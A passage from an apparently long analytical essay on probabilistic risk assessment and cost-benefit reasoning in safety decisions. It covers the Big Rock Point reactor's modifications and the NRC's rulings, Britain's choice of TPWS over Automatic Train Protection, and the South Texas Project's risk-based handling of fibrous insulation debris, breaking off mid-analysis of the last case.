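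The company nevertheless argued that the plant could run at an acceptably low risk, because a core accident there would do much less harm than one at a large reactor. Buckman compared it with Surry, a large plant in Virginia. Big Rock Point had a tenth of Surry's heat output and less than a sixth of its fuel, but its containment was about half as large, so it had much more space for each unit of heat or gas that an accident produced. If all the zirconium in the core reacted with water, hydrogen would make up 7 to 8% of the containment atmosphere, compared with 12 to 14% at Surry. A release would also expose fewer people, because few lived near the plant.

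The slides included a rough comparison with safety goals proposed to the NRC at the time. Before any modifications, the plant's estimated chance of a large-scale fuel melt exceeded the proposed upper limit of 1 in 2,000 a year, but its risks of early deaths and cancer deaths were below the proposed goals. The NRC's staff later accepted much of this reasoning. In the *Integrated Plant Safety Assessment* (1984), they wrote that an accident at the site would have far less severe consequences than one at the typical plants for which they had developed their criteria.

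But a small core and a remote site do little to protect the people inside the plant. The valves that relieved reactor pressure discharged straight into the containment, where people normally worked. According to the NRC, nobody could survive there after two minutes of such a discharge. The argument also depended on the containment holding, and the company's comparison put the chance of a large uncontrolled release after a melt above the proposed limit of 1 in 10. The owner also had reason to worry about core damage, because a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year meant about a 2% risk of losing the reactor over 20 years, even if nobody outside was harmed.

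### Three ways to supply the emergency condenser

The clearest example of the company's use of the PRA is the emergency condenser. It cooled steam from the reactor and returned it as water when the plant could not use its main condenser. It needed a supply of fresh water to keep working. One source was the fire system, but a crew member had to enter the containment and open a valve by hand. The other was a pump for purified water, which had no emergency power. If the emergency condenser failed, reactor pressure would rise until the safety valves opened, and one of them might then stick open.

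The company compared three modifications. The table gives their effects as Buckman presented them, with the frequencies in accidents per 10,000 years.

| Modification | Chance that the water supply still fails | Core damage with a stuck-open valve | Total CDF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 2.9 | 9.75 |
| Fire-water valve that the crew opens remotely | 0.81% | 0.68 | 6.76 |
| Fire-water valve that opens automatically | 0.71% | 0.67 | 6.75 |
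| Emergency power for the existing pump and an air compressor | about 1% | 1.9 | 8.36 |

The remotely operated valve cut the total by 31%. Making it automatic cut the total by only another 1 in 1,000,000 a year, about 1/300 of the remote valve's reduction. If the remote valve were worth $3 million in accidents avoided, automation would add about $10,000. An owner could therefore easily justify the valve but refuse to pay much to automate it.

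The failure rates explain the tiny difference. The valve would fail to open about 7 times in 1,000, whether a person or a circuit gave the command. Automation removed only the chance that the crew would forget to give it, which the analysts put at 1 in 1,000. If the crew forgot 1 time in 100, automation would be worth roughly ten times as much, though still far less than the valve. But the same study assumed that the crew would fail 1 time in 4 at another emergency task, which had a vague written procedure. At that rate, automation would matter a great deal. The case for the cheaper valve therefore depended on clear procedures as well as on equipment.

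Emergency power for the existing equipment gave less than half the benefit of a new valve, even though the chance that the equipment would fail was similar. This is probably because emergency power helps only when the plant has lost its normal supply, whereas safety valves can also stick open in other accidents. Buckman gave no prices for the three options, so the comparison shows their benefits but not which one the company should have bought.

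### A smaller shutdown panel

A fire could disable the control room or its cables, so the fire rule, Appendix R to the NRC's reactor regulations, called for a separate place where the crew could shut down the plant. The company compared the shutdown panel the rule required with one based on the PRA.

Both versions gave the crew control of the main steam isolation valve and of the emergency condenser's outlet and water-supply valves. They differed most in how they cooled the reactor in the hours and days after shutdown. The rule required control of a shutdown cooling pump and its valves, a reactor cooling water pump and a service water pump, along with a way to power them all from the emergency diesel. The company's version relied on the emergency condenser for this later cooling too, and needed only a water-supply valve that the crew could open remotely or by hand. It exceeded the rule in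 one respect, by covering both of the condenser's loops instead of one.

This was a reasonable way to make a panel cheaper. The condenser could cool the reactor for a long time if it had water, and the PRA had already identified the water supply as a weak point. But it reduced diversity, because the crew would depend on the condenser both immediately after a fire and later.

The NRC approved the company's alternative in March 1983 as part of an exemption from part of Appendix R, with no open issues. In its own limited PRA, the staff then ranked the panel, which the company still had to install, as the most valuable of 37 proposed safety changes. The staff estimated that the panel would avoid 228 person-rem a year, worth $228,000 a year at the $1,000 per person-rem the NRC then used.

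### The argument over shielding

The NRC wanted owners to check whether workers could reach essential equipment after an accident had raised radiation levels in parts of the plant. Its guideline allowed a total dose of 5 rem for areas that workers entered only occasionally. The company used 25 rem, a limit for accident conditions, and found two places where repair crews would receive more than that.

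Workers might go to one of them, the screen house, to repair the system that sprayed water on the core. An hour after the worst accident, the dose rate there would be about 2,800 rem an hour, enough to deliver 25 rem in about half a minute. The company argued that shielding would be pointless because the core would melt before anyone could finish the repair.

The other was a heat exchanger room, where workers might repair the system that cooled and recirculated water later in an accident. They could have 17 hours for the repair, so shielding might allow them to prevent a melt. The company still rejected the shielding, because failures of that system accounted for only 2.4 of the total 9.8 in 10,000. According to Buckman's slides, repairing the system "would not significantly affect" the total.

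That figure alone does not justify refusing the shielding, because 2.4 out of 9.8 is about a quarter. It is nearly as much as the remote valve would remove, and the company regarded changes of that kind as highly cost-effective. Shielding would not prevent all these accidents, though, since the crew would still have to make the repair.

The company's own numbers supported a better argument against shielding. If the other modifications cut total CDF by a factor of 15 to 20, the new total would be at most about 0.65 in 10,000. Those modifications must therefore have removed most of the 2.4 in 10,000 that shielding might have addressed. An owner who compares each safeguard only with the unmodified plant can count the same benefit several times, or reject a safeguard for the wrong reason.

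In August 1981 the NRC postponed any shielding until it had reviewed the PRA. The NRC later ranked shielding eighth of the 37 changes in its own analysis. It estimated that shielding would avert up to 63 person-rem a year, because workers would be better able to repair failures of long-term cooling. The staff noted that better isolation of the containment would lower this ranking. In November 1983 the company submitted a further study of the doses workers might receive. The company estimated that the chance of anyone receiving 8 rem to the whole body or 30 rem to the thyroid was below 2 in 10,000 a year, and that more shielding would not be worth its cost. The staff agreed that no further action was necessary, because the calculated doses were "close to" the NRC's guidelines.

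### What the study left out

Consumers excluded sabotage from the PRA. This is understandable, because attackers choose when and where to strike, and analysts cannot use maintenance records to estimate the likelihood of an attack as they can for equipment failures. But a modification that looks redundant against accidental failures may still help against a deliberate attack, and an owner cannot use a PRA that excludes sabotage to determine whether it would.

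The company also didn't make a detailed estimate of the chance that the control rods would fail to shut the reactor down, and instead took a general figure from an earlier NRC report. At the March 1981 meeting, the NRC's staff told the company to review that figure in light of recent experience at reactors of the same type. Accidents of this kind contributed only 0.27 in 10,000 to the calculated CDF. If the true chance of failure were ten times the assumed one, their contribution would rise to 2.7 in 10,000, the second largest in the study, and the plant's total would grow by a quarter.

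The PRA tried to cover several subjects that analysts often treat badly, including fires, earthquakes and common-cause failures. For redundant equipment of the same type, it generally assumed that one failure in ten would also affect the duplicate. The company called this assumption conservative, but it was a rule of thumb that the analysts applied across the plant.

### What the NRC deferred, dropped and required

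Consumers Power Company sent the NRC the full PRA on 31 March 1981, as planned. At that time the backfit rule contained no cost test, and the NRC gave relief one item at a time, mostly by postponing a deadline or granting an exemption. For example, according to the NRC, it postponed the requirement for vents on the emergency condenser and committed to granting an exemption if it later decided that the plant did not need them.

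In 1983 the company asked the NRC to consider all its outstanding obligations together. The NRC already had a suitable process, the Systematic Evaluation Program, which it had begun in 1977 to compare older plants with current standards. According to the NRC, the company submitted 43 issues, which it had ranked mainly using its PRA, and the NRC's staff added 16 more. Some of the issues had little to do with reactor accidents, such as a pump that would save workers from filling an acid tank by hand.

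The staff did not adopt the company's ranking because they thought its scores involved too much judgement to be worth reviewing. Instead, they assessed each issue themselves and ran their own limited PRA. The table shows some of their estimates alongside the decisions in the NRC's 1984 report.

| Proposed change | Dose avoided, person-rem a year | Decision |
|---|---:|---|
| Alternate shutdown panel | 228 | Install the company's version |
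| Protect the condenser's inlet valves from short circuits | 204 | Install, as soon as possible |
| Keep debris out of the containment's ventilation valves | 111 | Install screens |
| Limit venting of the containment and test its valves more often | 99 | Improve the testing, without limiting venting |
| Radiation shielding for repair crews | up to 63 | Drop |
| Stop the feedwater pumps tripping after a sudden loss of load | 22 | Modify the controls |
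| Write procedures for recirculating water at high pressure | 6 | Write them |
| Add independent level instruments to the tank that receives water when the reactor shuts down | 4 | Drop |

The decisions broadly followed the benefits, but cost also mattered. The staff supported the recirculation procedures, which would avoid 6 person-rem a year, because the plant could use equipment it already had. They dropped the new level instruments, which would have avoided 4 person-rem a year, because adding them would have been expensive, even though the existing design did not meet the NRC's current requirements. The company calculated that the change to the feedwater controls would cost $960 for each person-rem avoided, just under the NRC's value of $1,000.

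The staff's separate analysis was useful in the case of the inlet valves. A fire could short-circuit the cables, close the valves and disable the emergency condenser. The same fire might also disable the backup cooling and cut off outside power, leaving the crew no way to shut the plant down safely. The company had committed to fixing the problem by rerouting one wire in each of two circuits, but ranked the work 32nd on its list. The staff ranked it third based on their PRA and urged the company not to wait until the end of its 1985 refuelling outage.

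The staff dropped or reduced several requirements that followed Three Mile Island. They accepted that the plant did not need better position indicators on its safety valves, because the crew could not control those valves and could detect a leak from other instruments. They also dropped hydrogen monitoring, but only after checking the company's claim that hydrogen would take months to approach a concentration that could burn. In the staff's worst case, it would take a few weeks. They still agreed that monitoring was unnecessary, because in that case the containment would more probably have failed in some other way, and in more likely accidents recovery work would have begun long before then.

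A core melt combined with a failed containment would make the control room essentially uninhabitable. The staff accepted that a ventilation system that could protect the crew would cost more than it was worth. They supported a cheaper option the company was considering, a seal between the control building and the building next to it.

The company got only part of what it wanted. It argued that none of three proposed fire barriers between redundant shutdown systems justified its cost. The NRC still required a heat shield for the condenser's valve cables, although the staff valued protecting the shutdown systems from fire at only 7 person-rem a year. The company also had to enlarge its emergency support centre and rewrite its emergency procedures, but it received more time for the procedures. In all, the 1984 report listed 18 changes to equipment, 20 to procedures or licence conditions, and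 22 subjects for further study.

Consumers permanently shut down Big Rock Point on 30 August 1997, according to the NRC. Those 16 further years without core damage are weak evidence that the PRA was right, because even an unmodified plant would have had more than a 98% chance of avoiding core damage over that period.

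## British railways, 1988–2003: a cheaper system in place of Automatic Train Protection

In 1994 British Rail, the state-owned railway, had to decide whether to install Automatic Train Protection (ATP) across the national network. ATP brakes a train when its driver fails to. Consumers Power had faced a similar choice when it contested changes to one small reactor.

British train drivers passed red signals 771 times in 1994/95, a mistake railways call a *signal passed at danger*. According to Dyer, in *The future for UK train protection systems*, these mistakes led to a fatal accident less than once every two years.

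The main defence at the time was the Automatic Warning System (AWS), which British Rail had installed between the 1950s and the 1980s. It sounds a warning in the cab as the train approaches a red signal and applies the brakes if the driver does not cancel the warning. If the driver cancels the warning but does not brake, AWS does not stop the train.

ATP removes that weakness. Equipment on the track and the train continuously monitors the train's speed and applies the brakes if it is too high for the signals or the speed limit. ATP can therefore prevent some derailments and buffer-stop collisions as well as collisions between trains.

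Two fatal crashes, at Clapham Junction in London in December 1988 and at Purley in March 1989, prompted the industry and the government to consider ATP, according to *Signalling system evolution and historical context*, a history by the rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR). ATP could not have prevented the Clapham crash, which was caused by a signalling fault. It acts on what the signals show, so it does not protect a train from a signal that wrongly shows the line is clear. The Clapham inquiry still recommended that British Rail fit ATP across the network after trying it out. British Rail already intended to do so, and set up pilot schemes on the Chiltern and Great Western lines out of London.

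Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, describes the principle behind such commitments, which is that a railway should adopt any measure that can eliminate a known risk. This principle ignores the size of the risk and the cost of the measure. It is still persuasive, because passengers in a train crash are blameless and whoever refused the measure may be blamed for their deaths.

### The 1994 review

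By 1994 the pilot schemes had shown that ATP was technically workable but poor value for money. British Rail estimated that a network-wide system would have a net cash cost of about £759 million over 20 years, according to Hansard (1996), the official record of Parliament.

In summarising the costs and benefits, Evans discounts both at 8% a year. On that basis, ATP would have cost £482 million and produced £57 million in safety benefits, or 12p for every pound spent. Of those benefits, £25 million came from preventing deaths and injuries and £32 million from avoiding damage and disruption.

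Evans valued preventing a death at £784,000, so the £25 million corresponds to preventing about 32 deaths, with injuries counted as fractions of a death. Subtracting the £32 million of avoided damage from the cost leaves £450 million, or about £14 million per death prevented, which is 18 times the value Evans used.

Brian Mawhinney, the transport secretary, announced in March 1995 that the government would not fit ATP across the network. According to his statement in Hansard (1995), the accidents ATP would prevent caused about 3% of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides. This low share suggests that the railway could find better uses for several hundred million pounds, but it is not conclusive, since a cheap way of preventing 3% of the harm would be worth having.

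Mawhinney relied on the Health and Safety Commission (HSC), the body that then oversaw the HSE. The HSC found British Rail's report thorough and sound, and agreed that the costs far outweighed the benefits. It also thought that spending the money on other safety measures would save more lives. In its view, network-wide ATP was not reasonably practicable, so the railway had no legal duty to install it.

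ATP cost about 8.5 times its benefit on Evans's figures. HSE's nuclear inspectors started from the rule that a safety measure could be refused if its cost was more than 2 times its benefit for low risks to the public, or 10 times for high ones. Under that rule, the railway could have refused ATP if the risk was low, but not if it was high. Treating the risk as low was reasonable because the accidents were so rare, but the refusal depended on that judgement.

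The HSC still advised the government to make ATP or something similar standard on new high-speed lines, and to consider it in major resignalling projects. The two pilot schemes would stay in service. Railtrack, which was taking over the track and signals under privatisation, would look for places where ATP or another device gave value for money.

Mawhinney also described two cheaper devices. One would remind a driver who had stopped at a red signal not to start again before it cleared, and might deliver up to 25% of ATP's benefit. The other, which became the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), would add automatic braking to AWS for trains approaching a red signal too fast. Engineers were still drawing up the TPWS specification in March 1995, so the government was giving up ATP, which had worked in trials, for a system that had not yet been built.

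### How TPWS works

TPWS uses pairs of radio loops laid on the track. One pair lies some distance before the signal and forms a speed trap. When the signal is red, the first loop starts a timer on the train. If the train reaches the second loop before the timer finishes, it is going too fast, and TPWS applies the brakes.

The other pair is at the signal itself. If a train passes the signal at red, TPWS applies the brakes whatever the train's speed. A driver who keeps to the permitted speed and stops at the signal never triggers either pair.

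TPWS may stop a train only after it has passed the signal. The train then has to stop within the *overlap*, the stretch of track between the signal and the point where it could hit another train. The standard overlap is 200 yards. Engineers calculated that basic TPWS could stop a train at 74 mph within that distance if its brakes slowed it at 12% of the acceleration due to gravity.

About a third of British rail mileage allowed speeds above 75 mph. A faster train would overrun, and simple physics shows by how much. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a train that approaches at $v$ mph and brakes at the same rate over the same distance will leave the overlap at

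$$\sqrt{v^2 - 74^2} \text{ mph}.$$

A train initially travelling at 100 mph would still be going at 67 mph, and one initially travelling at 125 mph would be going at about 101 mph. TPWS would make a high-speed collision somewhat less violent, but it could not reliably prevent one.

Many trains also braked less sharply than the calculation assumed, and some overlaps were shorter than 200 yards. TPWS used parts of AWS, which had a poor maintenance record. TPWS was also not fail-safe, so a fault could leave the train unprotected without warning the driver.

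In 2001 a public inquiry concluded that TPWS would still reduce deaths from trains passing red signals by about two-thirds. By then the estimated cost had passed £450 million.

### Southall and Ladbroke Grove

On 19 September 1997 a high-speed train passed a red signal at Southall, west of London, and crashed, killing seven people. ATP would have prevented the accident, but the cheaper Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) would not have. The train had ATP equipment on board because it ran on one of the two pilot lines, but the equipment was not in use. The Automatic Warning System (AWS) was also off because nobody had repaired a reported fault.

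Southall is therefore weak evidence against the decision not to fit ATP everywhere, because the railway had already bought the equipment needed there but had not switched it on. The government had promised to keep the pilot schemes in service, but the Great Western pilot came close to being abandoned, which Dyer attributes to a lack of commitment. The operator might have taken ATP more seriously if the whole network had been adopting it.

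On 5 October 1999 a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, on the approach to Paddington station in London, and 31 people died in the resulting collision. Either TPWS or ATP would have prevented the accident, since both enforce red signals. Drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in roughly the previous five years, according to *Cullen 2 Railtrack 0*, a summary of the inquiry by the law firm Thompsons.

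### The 1999 regulations and the Uff-Cullen inquiry

Ministers decided in 1998 to make TPWS compulsory. According to Hansard (2000), they put the Railway Safety Regulations before Parliament on 10 August 1999, eight weeks before the Ladbroke Grove crash. The regulations required the railway to fit TPWS by 2004. After the crash, Railtrack brought its own target forward to 2003.

The government needed regulations because the general duty to do what is reasonably practicable might not have been enough to require TPWS. Evans puts the cost of TPWS at £550 million and its benefit at £99 million, a return of 18p in the pound. An operator could have refused TPWS for the same reason the railway had refused ATP. By passing a specific law, the government avoided this argument and in effect put a higher value on preventing these deaths than on preventing others.

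The regulations also required full ATP wherever reasonably practicable. According to Rail Engineer's *Chiltern ATP obsolescence*, both pilot systems therefore had to remain in service alongside TPWS.

Professor John Uff and Lord Cullen, who were leading the separate inquiries into Southall and Ladbroke Grove, held a joint inquiry into train protection and reported in March 2001. They had considerable reservations about TPWS's effectiveness but recommended that the railway continue installing it as a stopgap. They did not want British Rail's ATP extended significantly. It was old technology, and the main lines would soon have to replace it with the European Train Control System (ETCS), a newer form of ATP that European law required there.

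The inquiry into both crashes therefore left the 1995 decision in place, at least for the system that British Rail had tested, but disagreed with the reasoning behind the decision. Uff and Cullen concluded that cost-benefit analysis should not be the only criterion. They accepted that any future form of ATP would cost many times what such an analysis could justify, but found a general consensus in favour of paying for it anyway. They also noted that the public regards some disasters as intolerable whatever it costs to prevent them.

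This argument has some merit, because a government may legitimately spend money on what voters fear most. But Uff and Cullen left ministers to decide whether the same money would save more lives if spent on other rail schemes or on the roads. The HSC had based its 1995 advice on that question.

Uff and Cullen proposed that regulations should require ETCS for all trains running above 100 mph by 2010. A later economic review, HSE's *Train Protection*, concluded that their inquiry's timetable was not appropriate, although it found serious weaknesses in the industry's analysis. Uff and Cullen had expected TPWS to last no more than ten years, but ORR now expects it to remain in use for many more.

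### Testing the choice

Evans identifies two weaknesses in the 1994 figures. The 8% discount rate was higher than analysts would use now, which made ATP look worse. But he thinks with hindsight that the estimated cost was too low, which would have made ATP look better.

Changing the discount rate would not make ATP's benefits exceed its cost. If the benefits were spread evenly over the 20 years, they would total about £116 million undiscounted. Even if the cost stayed at the discounted figure of £482 million, ATP would provide only 24p of benefit per pound of cost.

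Evans's figures imply that ATP would have prevented a little over three deaths a year. The crashes at Southall and Ladbroke Grove killed 38 people, an average of nearly eight a year from 1995 to 1999. This suggests that the estimate may have been too low, though the average overstates the risk because the period was chosen to include both disasters. But ATP's benefit would have had to be more than eight times the estimate to cover its cost.

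A different method gave a result more favourable to ATP. Riddington, Beck and Cowie (2004), in *Evaluating train protection systems*, criticised the usual practice of reducing a rare catastrophe to a single average. Like PRA analysts, they used Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with varying inputs, to evaluate ATP on a route west of London. ATP had a positive value in more than half the runs.

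Simulation gives decision-makers more information than an average because it shows how often an investment would pay off, but it does not normally make a bad investment look good. In most runs of a rare-disaster model, no disaster happens and the railway loses what it spent, while a few runs show a very large gain, so the average result should be better than the typical one. If ATP paid off in more than half the runs, Riddington and colleagues probably assumed a higher risk of accidents, a higher value for preventing a death, or a lower cost than Evans did.

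Some of those assumptions may have been right for that route. ATP has more benefit on a busy line where fast trains cross each other's paths than on a quiet branch line. The simulation is therefore compatible with Evans's conclusion about the whole network and supports the HSC's advice to consider ATP on parts of it.

A higher value for preventing deaths is harder to defend. Riddington and colleagues made their own estimate of the right value for railways. Evans reports three British studies, all of which found that people do not want a special premium on preventing deaths in large accidents. One found that people valued preventing rail and road deaths about equally, even in the aftermath of Ladbroke Grove. ATP would have broken even across the network only at 18 times the value Evans used.

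Other countries nonetheless installed ATP. By 2009 it covered 99% of track in the Netherlands and 90% in Germany, compared with about 4% in the UK. In 2008 the US Congress required a similar system after a crash in California killed 25 people, although the Federal Railroad Administration estimated its safety benefits at only about 5p per pound of cost. These decisions show that British ministers could have chosen differently, but not that ATP was better value elsewhere. Evans thinks its main justification may be benefits other than safety, such as extra capacity, which researchers have found hard to measure.

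The 1995 decision looks worse when ATP is compared with TPWS. The table shows Evans's figures for both systems without discounting, again assuming that ATP's benefits were spread evenly over the 20 years. It uses British Rail's cash estimate for ATP's cost.

| Over 20 years | ATP, 1994 estimate | TPWS, 2002 estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cost | £759 million | £550 million |
| Deaths prevented, with injuries as fractions | about 65 | about 47 |
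| Cost per death prevented | about £12 million | about £12 million |

TPWS gave a little over 70% of ATP's benefit, close to the inquiry's figure of two-thirds, for a little over 70% of the cost. The comparison is rough, because the prices are eight years apart and ATP would probably have cost more than British Rail expected. Adjusting for either would favour TPWS. Even so, TPWS was much poorer value than ministers had been led to expect. Dyer reports that it had become substantially more complex and expensive by the time trials began in 1998.

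TPWS has had a good safety record. Evans found that between its completion and early 2012, a period of just over eight years, there were no fatal accidents that ATP would have prevented. If such accidents had continued at a rate of one every two years, there would have been four on average over that period, and only about a 2% chance of none. The true rate was lower, and train accidents had been declining for decades, so TPWS does not explain the whole improvement. If TPWS cut the rate by two-thirds, as the inquiry expected, the chance of no such accidents would have been about one in four. The record is good evidence that TPWS worked, but it is too short to show that it worked better than expected.

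Estimates of how much TPWS reduced risk vary. *Option selection report for the Chiltern Train Protection Strategy* (Dray, 2020) attributes a 90% fall in the risk from trains passing red signals to TPWS and other measures combined. An industry document on Railway Gazette's website attributes a 60% reduction to TPWS, but that figure also covers the risk from speeding and collisions with buffer stops.

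### The cost of the delay

The railway could have chosen TPWS in 1995 and fitted it much sooner. In November 1996 the government told Parliament that Railtrack would test TPWS in 1997 and begin installing it by early 1998, starting where the risk was greatest (Hansard, 1996). Trials began only in 1998, and the railway completed the installation in 2002 and 2003.

If Railtrack had kept to its original timetable, it would have had more than 18 months before the Ladbroke Grove crash to fit TPWS at the most dangerous signals. The signal there was an obvious candidate because drivers had often passed it at danger. The trains also needed equipment, so prompt installation might not have prevented the crash. But the 31 deaths are stronger evidence against the delay than against the choice of TPWS over ATP, because a network-wide ATP programme would also have taken years and might not have reached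 Ladbroke Grove by 1999.

Dyer reports that the project lost much of its momentum during privatisation, and that the inquiry found little evidence of long-term planning. The 1995 announcement had also given Railtrack little reason to hurry. The HSC wanted a proposed strategy from Railtrack by June, and Mawhinney asked the HSC for a progress report in July, but he set no deadline for a working substitute. In March 1997 the government was still describing TPWS as subject to "technical feasibility and the test of reasonable practicability", according to Hansard (1997), so the replacement for ATP could still be rejected on the same cost test as ATP itself.

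### Replacing the pilot system on the Chiltern line

Once the regulations were in force, an operator that wanted to remove train protection needed an exemption from the regulator. In 2007 the regulator allowed Network Rail, Railtrack's successor, to remove TPWS at certain speed restrictions on curves. Network Rail's analysis had found that TPWS had no safety benefit at about 40% of the sites with permanent restrictions, according to Rail Technology Magazine's *ORR grants Network Rail exemption for the removal of TPWS* (2007).

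The problem was harder on the Chiltern line, where by 2020 the ATP was nearly 30 years old, the manufacturer no longer made it, and Network Rail was running out of spare parts. Network Rail and the train operator, Chiltern Railways, commissioned a risk assessment from a consultancy and compared nine options at a workshop in January 2020. The table shows six of the options, with Dray's estimates of how many deaths each would prevent over 30 years compared with switching ATP off.

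| Option | Deaths prevented in 30 years, with injuries as fractions | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Switch ATP off and rely on existing TPWS | 0 | £0 | Rejected |
| Improve trackside TPWS where ATP was fitted | 0.098 | £20.8 million | Rejected |
| Improve trackside TPWS as far as Birmingham | 0.196 | £39.0 million | Rejected |
| Improve trackside TPWS where ATP was fitted, and TPWS on trains | 0.191 | £24.9 million | Chosen |
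| Improve trackside TPWS as far as Birmingham, and TPWS on trains | 0.293 | £43.2 million | Rejected |
| Install full ETCS | 0.182 | At least £143 million | Rejected |

Keeping ATP would have prevented 0.174 deaths but was no longer practical. The remaining two options depended on equipment that was still in development.

Switching ATP off would have raised the risk of train accidents on that part of the line by about 40%. Although passengers would still have had about the same protection as on most of the network, Network Rail's managers considered the increase intolerable because they had achievable ways to avoid it. They also rejected improving trackside TPWS as far as Birmingham without changing the trains. This would have reduced total risk slightly, but it would have made passengers safer on one part of the route and less safe on another.

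The chosen option costs about £130 million for each death it prevents. Its benefit-cost ratio is 0.012, a tenth of the ratio at which the government refused ATP in 1995. On cost alone, Network Rail could easily have justified relying on the existing TPWS. It spent the money because it treated the safety level Chiltern passengers already had as a minimum, and because the law required more than basic TPWS on that line.

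Cost did limit how far Network Rail would go beyond that minimum. Extending the better trackside equipment to Birmingham would have cost another £18.2 million and prevented about 0.1 more deaths, or roughly £180 million per death prevented. Dray calls this extra cost vastly disproportionate, though the cost per death is less than one and a half times what Network Rail accepted. The budget also covered the chosen option but not the larger one.

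The new equipment on the trains was much better value than the trackside improvements. Adding it to them roughly doubled the benefit for about £4 million more. The workshop did not consider installing the train equipment alone. That would probably have left the risk higher than with ATP, but a review that was free to accept a small increase in risk should have examined the option.

ORR granted an exemption in August 2020. In the exemption letter, *Railway Safety Regulations 1999* (Appleton, 2020), the deputy chief inspector of railways accepted that improved TPWS would leave the risk at a similar level to ATP. He also allowed trains whose ATP had failed beyond repair to keep running on basic TPWS in the meantime. Withdrawing them would have caused cancellations and crowding, which the companies had assessed as more dangerous.

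This time the companies had deadlines for the substitute. They had to report to ORR and meet with it every three months, and ORR could revoke the exemption if they fell behind. Network Rail asked to run on improved TPWS until 31 December 2027, and the companies have committed to reviewing, near the end of the exemption, whether they need another.

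## South Texas, 2010–2017: a risk calculation in place of replacing pipe insulation

In July 2017 the NRC allowed the South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant in Matagorda County, Texas, to keep fibrous insulation that could block its emergency cooling if a large pipe broke. The plant's owner had already fitted better equipment and offered a risk calculation instead of replacing the insulation, whereas the companies on the Chiltern line had replaced one piece of equipment with a cheaper one.

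### How insulation can stop the cooling

Water under high pressure carries heat away from the fuel in these reactors. If a large pipe breaks, the water escapes, and emergency pumps inject more from a tank. When the tank runs low, the pumps switch to the water that has collected on the containment floor. This water drains through strainers into pits called *sumps*, and the pumps send it back to the reactor.

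The jet from the broken pipe also strips insulation from nearby pipes and equipment. The water carries this debris to the strainers, where it can build up until the pumps cannot draw enough water. Fine fibres can pass through the strainers, collect around the fuel and obstruct the flow there. South Texas's three sumps all receive water from the same floor, so debris could disable them together, a common-cause failure like the one in the flood example.

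The NRC's staff had worried about debris since the 1970s. In 1996, after debris plugged strainers at several boiling water reactors, the NRC opened Generic Safety Issue 191 to study the danger at pressurised water reactors, the type at South Texas. In September 2004 it asked the owners of pressurised water reactors to check whether their cooling would still work despite the debris and to make any necessary changes.

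The two main remedies were to enlarge the strainers and to remove the insulation. South Texas enlarged its strainers in 2006 and 2007. In the NRC's *643rd Meeting Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2017), the transcript of a meeting of the agency's expert advisory committee, the plant's engineers said that each of the three strainers had grown from 155 to 1,818 square feet. *Generic Safety Issue 191* (2018), an account from the plant's side by Billings, Kaspar and Kee, gives 56 and 1,880 square feet. The owner also removed calcium silicate insulation, which clogs strainers badly, from around the reactor vessel's nozzles.

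Removing the fibre would have been much harder because fibreglass covered nearly all the insulated pipes and equipment inside the containment. The plant's staff told the committee that the work would cost about $55 million and expose workers to almost 88 rem at each reactor, compared with about 20 rem in a normal operating cycle. Billings and colleagues put the total dose avoided at 176 rem and the saving at about $43 million.

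### How a new assumption undid the tests

In July 2008 engineers tested a full-size section of the new strainer in a water channel in Massachusetts. They had estimated what four large pipe breaks would release, and the strainer passed with the largest estimated amount of each kind of debris.

The estimate depended on how far from the break the jet would destroy insulation. The engineers had assumed it would strip fibreglass up to seven pipe diameters away, but after the tests the accepted figure became 17. For a 31-inch break, this increased the radius of the damaged zone from about 18 feet to about 44 feet, and its volume by a factor of about 14. Debris would not have increased by exactly that factor, since concrete walls stop the jet and insulation is unevenly spread. But the test no longer covered the worst breaks, because under the new assumption a break of only about 13 inches would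 damage as large a zone as the engineers had expected from a 31-inch one.

By 2010 the issue had been open for 14 years. Owners had made progress, but the NRC's staff kept finding new concerns, and plants with a lot of fibre had the most difficulty. Late that year the NRC's commissioners told the staff to look for other ways to close the issue, including risk-based methods, and to be "creative and innovative". South Texas volunteered to try such a method.

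In 2012 the commissioners approved three options for owners. The first was to use existing approved models. The second was to take longer and either refine the tests or calculate the risk. The third was to use conventional methods for the strainers and a risk calculation for debris inside the reactor. Owners who took extra time also had to have measures to cope with a blockage.

### The first calculation

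South Texas first tried to model the whole problem probabilistically. Its software, CASA Grande, varied up to 50 quantities, such as the amount of debris and when it reached the strainers, across many thousands of accident sequences. The plant's probabilistic risk assessment then used the failure probabilities it produced. The engineers compared the plant with a hypothetical version without insulation debris. In 2011 they estimated that debris raised the core damage frequency by 4.96 in 10 million per year.

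The NRC's staff saw merit in this approach but found too much uncertainty in it. They objected to several parts of the model:

- The first estimate ignored chemicals that form when hot water reacts with materials in the containment, and that can make a bed of debris harder for water to pass through. The owner ran 30-day experiments, which supported its view that the effect was negligible, but it still included chemicals in later calculations.
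- The formulas for how much a given bed of debris would slow the water did not have enough test data behind them. By late 2014 the owner expected that the tests needed to settle this could take many years.
- The owner had used a new model for the frequency of pipe breaks. It replaced this with one whose total matched the frequencies in an existing NRC report, but disagreement continued over how to combine the experts' estimates behind them.
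- Boric acid in the cooling water might crystallise and block the reactor. The owner built a small heated model of a reactor core and found little effect on the flow, even at very high concentrations.

The owner proposed a simpler method that avoided many of the disputed calculations, rather than spend years defending each part of the model. It submitted a revised application in August 2015. According to Billings and colleagues, the change made irrelevant about half of the 300 or more questions the NRC had asked by then.

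### Risk over Deterministic

The new method was called Risk over Deterministic, or RoverD. A *deterministic* analysis assumes that a specified accident happens, however unlikely it is, and checks whether the plant can withstand it. Under RoverD, the owner used this approach for every break it could show the plant would survive, and calculated the risk only from the rest.

The engineers began with the 2008 test, in which the strainers had kept working with debris equivalent to 191.78 pounds of fine fibre. They chose fine fibre as the measure because water carries it most easily. The test had not shown how much debris would make the strainers fail, but the engineers assumed that any larger amount of fibre would cause core damage.

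They then simulated breaks of different sizes and directions at about 628 welds in a three-dimensional model of the containment. They used the new figure of 17 diameters and assumed that only concrete walls would shield insulation from the jet. At 575 of the welds, no possible break produced more fine fibre than the test had covered. At the other 53, they looked for the smallest break that did.

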